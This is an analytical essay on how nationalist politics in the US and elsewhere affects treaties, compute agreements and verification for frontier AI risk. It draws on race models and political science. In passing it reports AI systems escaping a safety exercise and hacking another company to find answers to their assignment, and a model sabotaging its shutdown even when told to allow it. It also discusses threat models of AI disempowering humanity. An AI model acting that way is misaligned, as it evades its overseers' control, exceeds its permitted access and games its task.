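# Does nationalist opposition to AI help or hurt international coordination on frontier risks?

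## What is nationalist opposition to AI, and what would coordination require?

Nationalist opposition to AI is resistance to AI companies, or to AI development itself, in the name of a nation's sovereignty, workers or culture. It has appeared in several countries as governments discuss frontier risks, which are the large-scale dangers from the most capable AI systems. These dangers include losing human control of the systems and their use in cyberattacks or in making biological weapons. No state can remove them alone, because a system built in one country can do harm in every other. Coordination between states could range from a hotline between two governments to a treaty that stops the most dangerous development. Nationalist politics affects all these forms of coordination, helping in some cases and hurting in others.

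### Populism, nationalism and sovereignty

Populism sets a virtuous people against a corrupt elite and claims to speak for the people. Nationalism puts a nation's interests and self-rule before obligations to outsiders. The two often occur together, and many commentators treat them as the same thing. De Cleen (2017), in *Populism and nationalism*, distinguishes them by the groups they divide. Populism divides a large, powerless group from the small, illegitimately powerful one above it, while nationalism divides members of the nation from everyone outside it. A poor immigrant belongs to the people in the populist division but is an outsider in the nationalist one.

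Brubaker (2020), in an article also called *Populism and nationalism*, objects that real appeals to "the people" are productively ambiguous, since the phrase can evoke the common folk, the sovereign citizenry and a bounded national community all at once. That seems right about speeches, but negotiators have to deal with demands, which can differ sharply even when the slogans match.

A left populist can see the AI industry as a few billionaires profiting at workers' expense and conclude that a treaty is the best remedy. A treaty would bind companies in every country at once, so they could no longer argue that foreign competitors will never stop. A nationalist can instead want the industry to move faster. Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, describes both the US and China as promoting AI in the hope of economic and security advantages, and the Trump administration as trying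 to shield the industry from regulation.

De Cleen's work on Europe's radical right suggests that this second attitude is more common. These parties attack politicians, journalists and academics as a treacherous elite. But they mostly spare the nation's own business leaders, whom they have often treated as central to national prosperity, unless those leaders speak out against the party. If American nationalists follow that pattern, their hostility to American AI companies is unusual and might fade if the companies took their side on other matters.

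Claims about sovereignty cut across both categories, since they concern who decides. De Cleen finds that these claims also differ between left and right. Left populists in Greece, Spain and Latin America invoked national sovereignty mainly against particular economic policies, such as the austerity that European institutions and the International Monetary Fund demanded. The populist right objects more to losing national decision-making power as such. So even if both sides liked the content of a treaty restraining AI companies, it could satisfy left-wing defenders of sovereignty and still offend right-wing ones.

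Whether nationalists can accept international inspection of AI depends largely on how much self-rule they think a nation needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nationalism* raises the question of whether self-determination requires full statehood, with complete authority over domestic and international affairs, or something less. If it requires full statehood, a foreign inspector in a national data center is an intrusion whatever the treaty's purpose. A nation that needs less can accept the inspector and still govern itself, much as a person can sign a contract and stay free.

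### Three targets of opposition

Opponents differ in whom they oppose. Some oppose AI companies. Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, agree on little else, but both attack the companies in the name of working people. Others oppose a rival country's AI. The US, for example, restricts exports of advanced AI chips chiefly to hold back China. Still others oppose international bodies. Chatham House thinks the US withdrawal from the World Health Organization and from climate accords has undermined the existing institutions of international governance.

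A politician can hold all three positions or just one. The difference matters because a treaty on AI would restrain the companies, would probably require the rival's signature, and might create a new international body. Each target gives an opponent of AI a different reason to like or dislike the treaty. Outside the US and China, the first two targets tend to merge, since a Brazilian nationalist sees an American AI company as both a corporation and an arm of foreign power.

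### The risks, and why one country cannot stop alone

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute distinguish the dangers of AI used as a tool from those that arise when AI stops being a passive tool. The institute, a Californian nonprofit, regards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, as a threat to human survival. (Since September 2026 the US government has also used "super intelligence" as its name for AI in general.) People could use AI to mount cyberattacks, develop new biological weapons or upset the balance of military deterrence. Scher and colleagues think humanity would probably survive those catastrophes but might not survive AI systems able to disempower it permanently, whether the systems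 did so on purpose or as a side effect of pursuing other goals.

Researchers disagree about how likely the worst outcome is. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38 percent of respondents from top AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 10 percent or more, assuming AI comes to outperform people at all tasks.

Their case for coordination rests on how close the competitors are. They estimated in 2025 that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the US and China paused together without enforcement elsewhere, the pause would probably last a couple of years, until the next developer caught up. These are rough guesses, but even without exact figures, the reasoning implies that a country that restrains only its own companies gains time and then loses its lead.

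They also argue that a halt could attract allies who don't worry about extinction, because it would ease mass unemployment and the concentration of power as well as the danger of uncontrolled AI. This reasoning could apply to nationalists. The later conference version by Scher and colleagues mentions a public statement from late 2025 in which tens of thousands of people, including public figures, called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was scientific consensus on its safety and strong public support.

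### What states would have to give up

The forms of coordination below run roughly from the least demanding to the most.

| Form | Information | Money | Freedom of action | Inspection on its soil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident hotline | News of accidents, some of it embarrassing | Very little | Almost none | None |
| Shared testing | What its AI systems can do, including dangerous abilities | Some, for testers and secure facilities | Little, unless bad results can delay a release | Little or none |
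| Limits on military use | Some disclosure of military plans | Little | The weapons or attacks it renounces | Usually none |
| Compute agreement | Where its AI chips are, how many, and perhaps what they do | Monitoring, and possibly moving chips | The size or purpose of some computing projects | Likely, if the parties distrust each other |
| Halt to superintelligence | All of the above, and what its researchers work on | Lost products and profits | The right to build the most capable systems | Continuous |

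A hotline mainly prevents two governments from misreading each other. If one sees sudden activity at the other's data centers, or suffers an attack by an AI system of unclear origin, an official can call and ask. Scher and colleagues list US-China hotlines among the steps governments could take immediately.

Shared testing is harder because companies hold most of what the testers need. Scher and colleagues suggest that the US and China start with common standards for testing whether openly downloadable models could help someone make biological weapons. Later, the two countries would exchange confidential yearly reports on the purpose, abilities, hardware and data center locations of their most consequential systems. The reports would leave out algorithms and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. That omission is sensible because Chatham House, in an analysis that predates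 the US-China talks of autumn 2026, judged that China could not accept checks that gave outsiders access to confidential weights and training processes.

Limits on military use are hard to rank. Rivals can agree on them early because they need no inspectors and hardly any money. In 2024 the US and China reached an understanding against giving AI control over nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues propose adding a pledge not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals, banks or election systems. Their sequence of steps puts this pledge before secure channels between officials. But a general may find such a pledge harder to accept than a register of chips, and without inspection neither side can be sure the other is keeping it.

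A compute agreement is a deal to limit, report or inspect the use of AI chips and data centers, together known as compute. Such deals are attractive because chips are physical, which makes verification, or checking that each party keeps its word, more feasible than it would be for software alone. Frontier AI takes thousands of expensive, specialized chips from a handful of manufacturers, and the largest data centers are hard to hide because of their size and the power they draw. An agreement could be as light as a shared register or as strict as a cap on the largest projects.

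### The draft treaty for a halt

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues describes the most demanding form of coordination. The US and China would lead a coalition open to all other states. At first, only they would sit on its Executive Council, which would decide by consensus. Each could veto decisions made by the technical body below the council.

The limits would apply to training, the computation that produces an AI model. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training, so they limit the number of computing operations instead. States would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, a state would submit the training code and data in advance, and work could begin only after American and Chinese inspectors on site had approved it in writing. Runs below 10²² would need no permission.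 The ceiling is deliberately low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, so the treaty would halt frontier development and keep developers from repeating much of what they had already done.

States would have 120 days to bring every large group of AI chips into declared facilities, where inspectors could check compliance with the limits. "Large" means more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Existing data centers could stay in place and in private hands. The cutoff is based on the training limits. At a realistic but optimistic pace, 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Someone with a smaller hidden cluster could therefore train modest models but would struggle to reach the forbidden range.

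Counting chips would not be enough, because researchers keep finding ways to get more from each one. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third every year. At that rate, a model that needs 9 × 10²⁴ operations now would need only 10²⁴ in two years, and a developer could build it within the ceiling. So states would also restrict research into more efficient training and better AI chips. Scher and colleagues suggest checking compliance through interviews with researchers, protection for whistleblowers, and American and Chinese auditors inside selected organizations. They say restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think it is necessary here.

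The provisions near the end of the treaty may be the hardest for a nationalist to accept. A state could withdraw on 12 months' notice, but it would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters before leaving. If credible evidence showed that any country, even one that had never signed, was trying to build superintelligence, members could respond with sabotage and, as a last resort, military force. The US and China would have more protection than other states. Surprise inspections of undeclared sites need consensus on the Executive Council, so either power could block one on its own territory, although each would continue to watch the other with its own intelligence services. A nationalist in India or Brazil could reasonably see the treaty as a law that two foreign powers had written for everyone else.

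Scher and colleagues concede that the treaty would end the American lead in AI, hurt industry and financial markets, and delay useful technology, and that the political will for it did not exist when they wrote. They outline a series of steps that starts with joint declarations, followed by disclosure and trial inspections, before any binding halt. Whether governments can take these steps depends partly on what their citizens would tolerate.

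### The two-level game

*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) gave political scientists their standard model of how domestic politics affects international negotiation, the two-level game. A leader negotiates with foreign counterparts at one table and with legislators, party figures, government agencies and interest groups at another, and a deal has to work at both. A country's win-set is the set of all deals that would win approval at home, and an agreement is possible only where the parties' win-sets overlap.

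Approval need not mean a formal vote. In one of Putnam's examples, labor unions effectively reject an austerity program by refusing the cooperation it requires. AI companies could have a similar effect on a compute agreement by fighting inspectors in court.

Suppose we could rank AI agreements by strictness, from 0 for no limits to 100 for a complete halt under constant inspection. The numbers here are invented. American politics would accept anything from 20 to 60, and Chinese politics anything from 50 to 90. Only deals between 50 and 60 are then possible. Now let American attitudes change:

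| Situation | US accepts | China accepts | Possible deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 to 60 | 50 to 90 | 50 to 60 |
| Hostility to AI companies grows | 35 to 75 | 50 to 90 | 50 to 75 |
| Distrust of China also grows | 35 to 55 | 50 to 90 | 50 to 55 |
| Distrust of China grows further | 35 to 45 | 50 to 90 | None |

Hostility to the companies moves the whole American range up by 15 points, because voters who want the companies restrained will accept stricter rules and are less willing to accept very weak ones. Distrust of China lowers only the upper limit. A strict deal requires the United States to stop its companies on the basis of a Chinese promise and let Chinese inspectors into American data centers, and a distrustful public will refuse both. If hostility raises the upper limit by h points and distrust lowers it by d, the upper limit in this example becomes 60 + h − d. A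 deal is possible as long as that number is at least 50, which means d can be no larger than h + 10.

The upward shift can also be large enough to prevent a deal. If critics of the companies rejected everything below 95, the American range would lie entirely above the Chinese one.

Putnam's cases give some reason to expect this difference between the two attitudes. At the Bonn economic summit of 1978, the US agreed to free domestic oil prices, as West Germany and Japan wanted, and they agreed to stimulate their economies, as the US wanted. Putnam found that this was possible only because a powerful minority inside each government already favored, for domestic reasons, what the other countries were demanding. Americans who want limits on AI companies to protect jobs could play the same role in a negotiation with China, even if they dislike China.

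Distrust of a rival offers no such opening. Putnam observes that in talks over arms or territory, hardly anyone at home complains that the other side is giving up too much. Hawks and doves disagree over how far to risk a breakdown, and pressure from the hawks makes agreement harder. That pressure can also help a negotiator get better terms, since "my legislature will never accept that" is a strong argument when it is true. In the table, moderate distrust removes the strictest deals and leaves the mild ones that American hawks would find easier to accept, while further distrust removes all the deals.

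People who oppose international bodies resemble a third group in Putnam's account, the isolationists, who resist agreements largely regardless of the terms. Their strength depends on how much they think they would lose without an agreement. Putnam's rule is that the less constituents expect to lose, the smaller the win-set. Chatham House similarly argues that the US has no incentive to regulate its AI companies by treaty because it can regulate them at home. Critics who only want the companies out of local schools or farmland can get that without negotiating with China, but those who fear that China would build the same dangerous system six months later need an agreement with it.

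The effect of a large public backlash is therefore uncertain. Putnam notes that politicizing an issue often draws in groups that worry less about failing to reach an agreement, as seems to have happened with the Panama Canal treaties of the 1970s, and this leaves less room for compromise. A backlash over AI could do the same, or it could bring in people who think having no agreement is the greater danger.

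The foreign partner has to judge all this from outside. Putnam distinguishes a leader who chooses to break a promise from one who cannot get it approved at home, and argues that fear of the second can ruin a negotiation as surely as fear of the first. The US is especially prone to the second problem because a formal treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, so 34 of its 100 members can block one.

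## What do nationalist critics of AI companies want done about other countries?

On September 15, 2026, Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon both spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, organized the event, and several hundred people attended. Curi (2026), in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*, reported that the two men agreed closely about the industry. Sanders told AI chief executives to stop spending heavily on campaigns against candidates who favor strict rules. Bannon said Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs."

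Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon disagreed about China. Sanders asked Donald Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping that would pause the development of advanced AI. Bannon asked the US to "quarantine every aspect of the ecosystem" of AI from the Chinese Communist Party, with "no chips, no black marketed chips, no free ride off American technology." Sanders also wanted Congress to pass a law. According to *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026), Bannon thought Congress would take too long and called for executive action.

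Sanders and Bannon were both answering the objection that China will overtake the US if the US slows its own companies. Sanders would get China to agree to slow down too, which works only if the US can trust or check China's promise. Bannon would cut off the chips China needs to catch up, which works only if China cannot make them, smuggle them or do without them. The two approaches would also be hard to combine, because China has little reason to admit US inspectors while the US is cutting off its chips, unless the US offers to lift the cutoff in return. Bannon's reported remarks contained no such offer.

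### Sanders: a ban at home, agreements abroad

Sanders argued for the treaty partly by flattery. Shortly before the assembly, he called Trump a "great deal maker" and urged him to do with Xi what Reagan did with Gorbachev on nuclear weapons in the 1980s, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Urges 'Great Deal Maker' Trump to Forge 'Comprehensive' AI Treaty* (2026). But on stage he called Trump's ignorance about AI "truly embarrassing."

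Sanders's main reason for wanting a treaty is loss of control. In July 2026, more than a thousand of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment, according to Axios's *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice, according to Sanders's office in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. An accident like that threatens Americans whichever country's company causes it, which is why Sanders wants rules "at home and around the world."

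Sanders introduced a bill the week after the assembly with Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, gives the threshold for the pause as 10²⁵ training operations. That is ten times the ceiling in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, so a system like DeepSeek-V3 would not be paused. Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years, which Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

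The bill does have an international clause, which would make it American policy to pursue "international agreements, allied coordination, and policies such as export controls" so that nobody anywhere develops superintelligence, according to Sanders and Casar's summary. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the new department would have to work with the State Department on agreements for a ban.

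The clause obliges the government to try. The American ban and pause would not depend on other countries signing, so if none did, the US would have stopped alone. Casar acknowledged that some people in the industry object to a mandatory pause without an international agreement, and he said that voluntary commitments are "not how this works in any other industry." That is a good reason not to leave safety to the companies, but it doesn't address what the US would do if China did not pause.

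Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (March 2026) would halt the construction of AI data centers in the US and ban exports of AI hardware to any country without laws comparable to those he wants at home. Those laws would require a government to approve AI products before release, share the industry's wealth with the public, let communities reject data centers and make sure that the centers create union jobs. Probably no American ally has done all of this, so the embargo would likely apply to Germany and Japan as well as China.

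Sanders is therefore closer to Bannon on chips than their speeches suggest, but they differ on how the embargo could end. Under Sanders's bill, a country could get American chips again by passing the required laws, which gives foreign governments a reason to adopt similar rules. Bannon aims his quarantine at the Chinese Communist Party itself, so China couldn't end it by changing its laws.

### Hawley: inspect the companies, separate from China

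Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, proposed something close to Bannon's quarantine in the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act* (2025). He introduced the bill in January 2025, just after a cheap and capable model from DeepSeek had sent American technology stocks down. According to Hawley's office (2025), in *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China*, the bill would ban importing AI technology from China or exporting it there. It would also bar American companies from investing in Chinese AI and from doing AI research in China or with Chinese companies. Hawley argued that China would eventually use the money and data it received against the United States.

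The research ban would matter most for coordination. An American and a Chinese developer who wanted to compare ways of detecting dangerous abilities would be doing AI research together, and Hawley's announcement mentions no exception for safety. *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation* (Gupta and Reddie, 2025) argues that the bill could hurt American technical dominance, an objection that a nationalist might accept.

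Hawley connects his distrust of China to his distrust of the companies. From this point of view, an American company that does business in China is doubly at fault. He told Export Compliance Daily that he hoped recent revelations about Facebook and AI would make the bill to ban AI exports to China urgent (*Senator Hopes Bill to Ban AI Exports to China Will Gain Momentum*, 2025).

In September 2025 Senator Josh Hawley turned to the companies' conduct at home, introducing the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 with the Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal. The bill would require developers of advanced AI to join a Department of Energy testing program and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Anyone who released a system without complying would be fined at least $1 million a day.

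None of the program's duties concern agreements with other countries. The program could still help negotiators, because the department would have to propose ways to continuously monitor AI hardware and cloud computing. A government must be able to monitor them before it can credibly promise another government that it will limit them.

The department would also have to draw up options for "preventing or managing" superintelligence, "including potential nationalization." Nationalization could help or hurt international coordination. If the government owned the companies' most advanced systems, the companies could no longer lobby against a treaty. But the government might be less willing to give up its own AI than to restrain someone else's, especially once generals and intelligence agencies relied on it.

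### The National Conservatism speakers

Some critics on the right reject the claim that competition with China justifies the AI industry's speed. At the September 2025 National Conservatism conference, a gathering of the American nationalist right, Michael Toscano of the Family First Technology Initiative described the government's message as a demand that Americans give up everything to beat China, "including a happier future for your children and grandchildren."

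Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist at the University of New Mexico, called for a holy war against AI developers, whom he described as "traitors to our nation." He told Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the defense software company Palantir, that the AI industry was largely "globalist, secular, liberal." Bannon, closing the conference, said he was not sure that people in Silicon Valley were even dedicated to the United States.

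These speeches help explain how nationalists can attack their own country's companies, even though De Cleen found that Europe's radical right mostly spares national business leaders. Miller and Bannon in effect treat the AI companies as outsiders to the nation, so restraining them no longer looks like weakening America.

Critics can also use the same vocabulary against a treaty. A person who hates the companies for being globalist may hate an international inspectorate for the same reason. Trump told the United Nations General Assembly in September 2026 that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, Roll Call reported. Toscano's argument removes one reason to race with China, but someone who accepts it could still oppose any international agreement.

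### What the joint statements ask for

Much of this coalition had come together a year before the assembly to sign the superintelligence statement of October 2025. The signers included Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader who was among Trump's earliest supporters, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice also signed, as did the retired admiral Mike Mullen, five Nobel laureates and Prince Harry. Sanders quoted the statement in his data center bill.

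The signers called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is scientific consensus and public support for lifting it, but they did not say who should impose it or mention treaties or other countries. Signing therefore committed nobody to an international agreement. That omission probably widened the statement's appeal, since Bannon could read it as a demand for American action and a former diplomat could read it as a goal for negotiations.

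A poll released with the statement found that 30 percent of American adults thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI. Another 34 percent wanted it only after confirmation that people could control it and make it safe. These answers show broad support for restraint, but not how many of these people would accept a Chinese promise as part of it.

The Future of Life Institute, which organized that statement, is also behind the Pro-Human AI Declaration of 2026. Curi summarizes its demands as protecting human agency, avoiding concentrations of power and holding companies accountable. A government could pursue all of these without a foreign partner. The demand to avoid concentrations of power could divide the coalition over a treaty, because an opponent of international bodies might see a global AI regulator as one.

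### A nationalist case for a deal

In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) argued that Trump's style of nationalism could make an AI deal with China easier. Their premise was that the US cannot keep advanced AI to itself. Chinese systems were matching the best American ones within months. Export controls had slowed China down but had also pushed its researchers to get more out of each chip, as DeepSeek did with its R1 model. If both countries will have powerful AI anyway, the US gives up little by cooperating to prevent disasters.

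Brundage and Werner also thought confrontation could make the dangers worse. If Chinese leaders saw American AI as a threat to the Communist Party's rule, they might cut corners on safety, hasten an invasion of Taiwan, or build a giant data center faster than the US could match it. Brundage and Werner therefore wanted the US to reassure Beijing that it did not plan to use AI to destabilize the Party.

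The most original part is their political argument that an American president who no longer gives priority to a liberal international order can bargain with China over a single shared interest. Presidents who defended that order quarreled with China over human rights and much else. Trump had also shown some concern about losing control of AI, which he said could become "the rabbit that gets away."

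For verification, Brundage and Werner proposed tracking computing power, and they cited the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear tests at each other's sites. But their own evidence about DeepSeek weakens this proposal, because inspectors learn less from counting chips as Chinese researchers get better at working with fewer of them. Scher and colleagues address this problem by proposing restrictions on research itself, which is far more intrusive than anything Brundage and Werner suggest.

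The claim that China will inevitably catch up also depends on both countries improving at similar rates. If the leading country's AI systems began to speed up its own research, a lead of a few months could grow, and a nationalist who expected that would prefer to win the race. In the week of Xi's visit to Washington, Trump himself said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins."

A transactional president may be quicker both to sign a deal and to leave it. Neither country will open its data centers for a deal it expects to last a year. Some of the case also depended on particular people, such as Elon Musk, who Brundage and Werner hoped would use his influence in the administration. But by September 2026, Trump was at odds with Musk and other AI executives over their calls for more oversight, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti,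 2026).

In the spring of 2026, Patrick Dugan, an independent AI researcher, made a more partisan argument in *Republicans Need To Get A Superior AI Strategy*, published by the Daily Caller News Foundation. He thought a "grand bargain" with China was coming and wanted Republicans to write it. He argued that a Democratic president would negotiate politely and accept caps, criminal penalties and worldwide surveillance, while a Republican would use the trade war as leverage, keep the best AI classified and below superintelligence, and enforce the deal with the threat of war. Dugan also wanted to protect decentralized AI, which private people run on their own hardware, as a constitutional right.

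Dugan is more than 90 percent confident that if humanity survives to 2030, there will be such a bargain by then. Anyone who thinks survival depends on a bargain would give nearly the same number, so we can learn little from it about whether governments will agree to one.

His terms are also hard to verify. China could not easily confirm that a classified American system was below superintelligence, and a right to private AI limits what inspectors may search. Compromise on private AI is possible, since even the strict treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues exempts clusters with no more computing power than 16 H100 chips. Secrecy is a bigger obstacle because it would hide the systems that most worry the other side.

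Some supporters of a deal with China reject Sanders's way of restraining AI companies at home. In the conservative *Washington Examiner*, Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, called for an "enforceable, verifiable" agreement between Trump and Xi. When Sanders and Casar introduced their ban three weeks later, he praised them for taking the danger seriously but said he wanted "a more measured approach."

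### The nationalist case against one

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject any AI arms control agreement in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (National Institute Press). They argue that China favors arms control because it intends to cheat and because it is behind in AI models and chips, so it would gain from anything that slowed the leader.

These critics argue that China could cheat on a treaty more easily than the US because their legal systems differ. When the US ratifies a treaty, American courts and agencies enforce it against American companies. In China, the Communist Party stands above the courts and can excuse Chinese companies from complying. A treaty that relied on each country's own law would therefore bind mainly the US. This is a serious objection to a treaty based on promises, and a more serious one to a US ban that takes effect before China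 has promised anything.

This argument is weaker against a treaty with foreign inspectors, who would not depend on Chinese courts. The argument about delay is also weaker than it looks, because it mostly depends on China cheating. Suppose the US leads by six months and both countries agree to halt for a year. If both comply, the US still leads by about six months afterward. If only the US complies, China catches up halfway through the year and ends it six months ahead. A complying China could still use the time to learn from published research and build chip factories, so the American lead might shrink, but the large loss comes from undetected violations.

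So the case depends mainly on verification, which Dodge and Hochberg call almost impossible against a hostile regime. (They disclose that Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote this part of the article.) The same AI model can draft a legal brief and then a phishing campaign, and an inspector would see no change in the equipment. This is a strong argument against trying to verify how a country uses its AI, but a weaker one against limits on training, because the largest training runs need thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity.

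Dodge and Hochberg reply that neither computing time nor electricity can be inspected or capped. But they also say the US can hold China back by restricting its access to chip-making tools, advanced packaging and power generation. If American officials can find and block those things to enforce an export ban, inspectors should be able to count at least some of them for a treaty. Dodge and Hochberg concede that export barriers have to be enforced, and smuggling would be a problem for both policies.

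They conclude that the best counter to a sophisticated AI is a better one, which assumes that the AI will obey whoever built it. Their own evidence casts doubt on this, because they cite tests by Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behavior, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its shutdown program in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, it still interfered in seven. Those were contrived tests of an early reasoning model, but a country that worries about such behavior gains little protection by building a stronger system with the same fault.

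Nationalists who oppose limits on AI disagree about what Beijing wants. Dodge and Hochberg oppose limits because they think China wants them, but Trump opposed limits partly because he thought China did not. In a September 2026 post that dismissed fears of an AI takeover as a hoax, he wrote that Xi had just announced that China would do nothing to stand in AI's way (reported in Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

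### Where the coalition divides

Support for domestic rules on AI companies unites the critics. In the week of the assembly, Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their testing bill, citing the "rogue AI agent swarms" that had hacked public systems. Solender reported that members of both parties were also promoting two other bills, one to require a human-operated kill switch and a broader one called the Frontier Act. Republican leaders resisted. House Speaker Mike Johnson warned against smothering American innovation and signaled that the House would not act before the November elections.

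The Senate's voting rules make the division over China an obstacle to a treaty. Most laws need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, so critics on the left and right have good reason to work together on testing or kill switches. A treaty needs 67 if every senator votes. Senators who would vote with Sanders to inspect American data centers might vote against him if the inspectors were Chinese. Hawley's hostility to the companies widens the American win-set, the range of agreements the Senate would ratify, while his distrust of China narrows it.

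The disagreement stems partly from which danger each person thinks is worse. Dodge and Hochberg worry most about a China with superior AI, and Sanders about AI that nobody controls. Bannon worries about both, but he signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, and a quarantine might slow Chinese development without achieving that. If China could eventually build superintelligence with its own chips, the US would need either China's agreement not to build it or a way to stop it by force.

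Bannon's preference for executive action could also work against him. He wants the president to tighten export controls without waiting for Congress, but a president can also open talks with Xi without asking the Senate.

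## Does hostility between countries make an AI race more dangerous?

Bannon wants to cut China off because he assumes that a longer American lead makes Americans safer, while Sanders wants a treaty because he assumes that the race itself is the danger. Researchers have built mathematical models of AI races since at least 2013, and the best-known model partly supports both men. In it, the leading competitor can take more care when its lead is longer, but must take less when the competitors are more hostile to each other.

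### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.6, its AI works as intended with probability 0.6 and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 0.4.

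In the model in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021), a team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its enmity. Enmity is how bad the team thinks a rival's safe victory would be, from 0 (as good as its own) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). At enmity 0.4, for example, the team regards a rival's victory as 40 percent as bad as a disaster.

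Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by D. The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning. If it chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by choosing slightly less than s − D. Overtaking is then worth about s − D to the follower, since that is the chance that its own AI works. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s, which is the chance that the leader's AI works times the value of a rival's success. The follower holds back as long as

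(1 − e)s ≥ s − D,

which simplifies to s ≤ D/e. The leader therefore chooses safety of D/e, or 1 if D/e is greater than 1.

With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.6. The follower could overtake with safety just under 0.3, but it gains about as much by letting the leader win, because it values the leader's success half as much as its own. If the leader chose safety of 0.8, the follower could overtake with safety of nearly 0.5 and would prefer that to the 0.4 it would get by losing. At enmity 1, the follower gets nothing from the leader's success, so it would take any chance to overtake. The leader then has to cut its safety to 0.3, where even a follower that took no precautions could not pass it.

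Armstrong and colleagues also averaged the risk over the leads that chance might produce. For two teams with capabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, short leads are likelier than long ones, and a lead of D has probability density 2(1 − D). The risk of disaster is 1 − D/e when the lead is shorter than e, and zero otherwise. The average risk is

∫₀ᵉ (1 − D/e) · 2(1 − D) dD = e − e²/3.

The general formula in *Racing to the Precipice*, which covers any number of teams, reduces to the same expression for two teams. It gives an average risk of about 19 percent at enmity 0.2, 42 percent at 0.5 and 67 percent at 1. Adding competitors also raises the risk by a similar amount. With five teams at enmity 0.5, the risk is 67 percent, because the top two of five are usually closer together than two teams on their own.

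More information can raise or lower the risk. If two teams at enmity 0.5 know neither team's capability, they take full precautions and the risk is zero. If each knows only its own capability, which is perhaps closest to the position of rival governments, the risk is 56 percent. Learning the rival's capability as well lowers it to 42 percent. At enmity 1, learning the rival's capability makes no difference, and the risk stays at 67 percent. The yearly exchange of reports that Scher and colleagues propose would therefore help two moderately hostile countries more than two that dread each other's victory.

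### Hostility abroad and limits at home

Nationalist opposition can change both the lead and the enmity. The table starts from a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, and the size of each change is invented.

| Situation | Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| Hostility doubles | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| Leading country alone limits its companies | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
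| Trailing country alone limits its companies | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| Both limit their companies equally | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| Leading country cuts off the other's chips, and hostility doubles | 0.45 | 1 | 0.45 | 55% |

A halt to new data centers would raise the risk if the leading country adopted it and lower the risk if the trailing country did. Cutting off a rival's chips lengthens the lead, but it reduces the risk only if the lead grows by a larger proportion than the enmity. In the last row, the lead grows by half while enmity doubles, so the cutoff raises the risk. A cutoff can also add a competitor, as when Britain built its own atomic bomb after the US ended nuclear cooperation in 1946.

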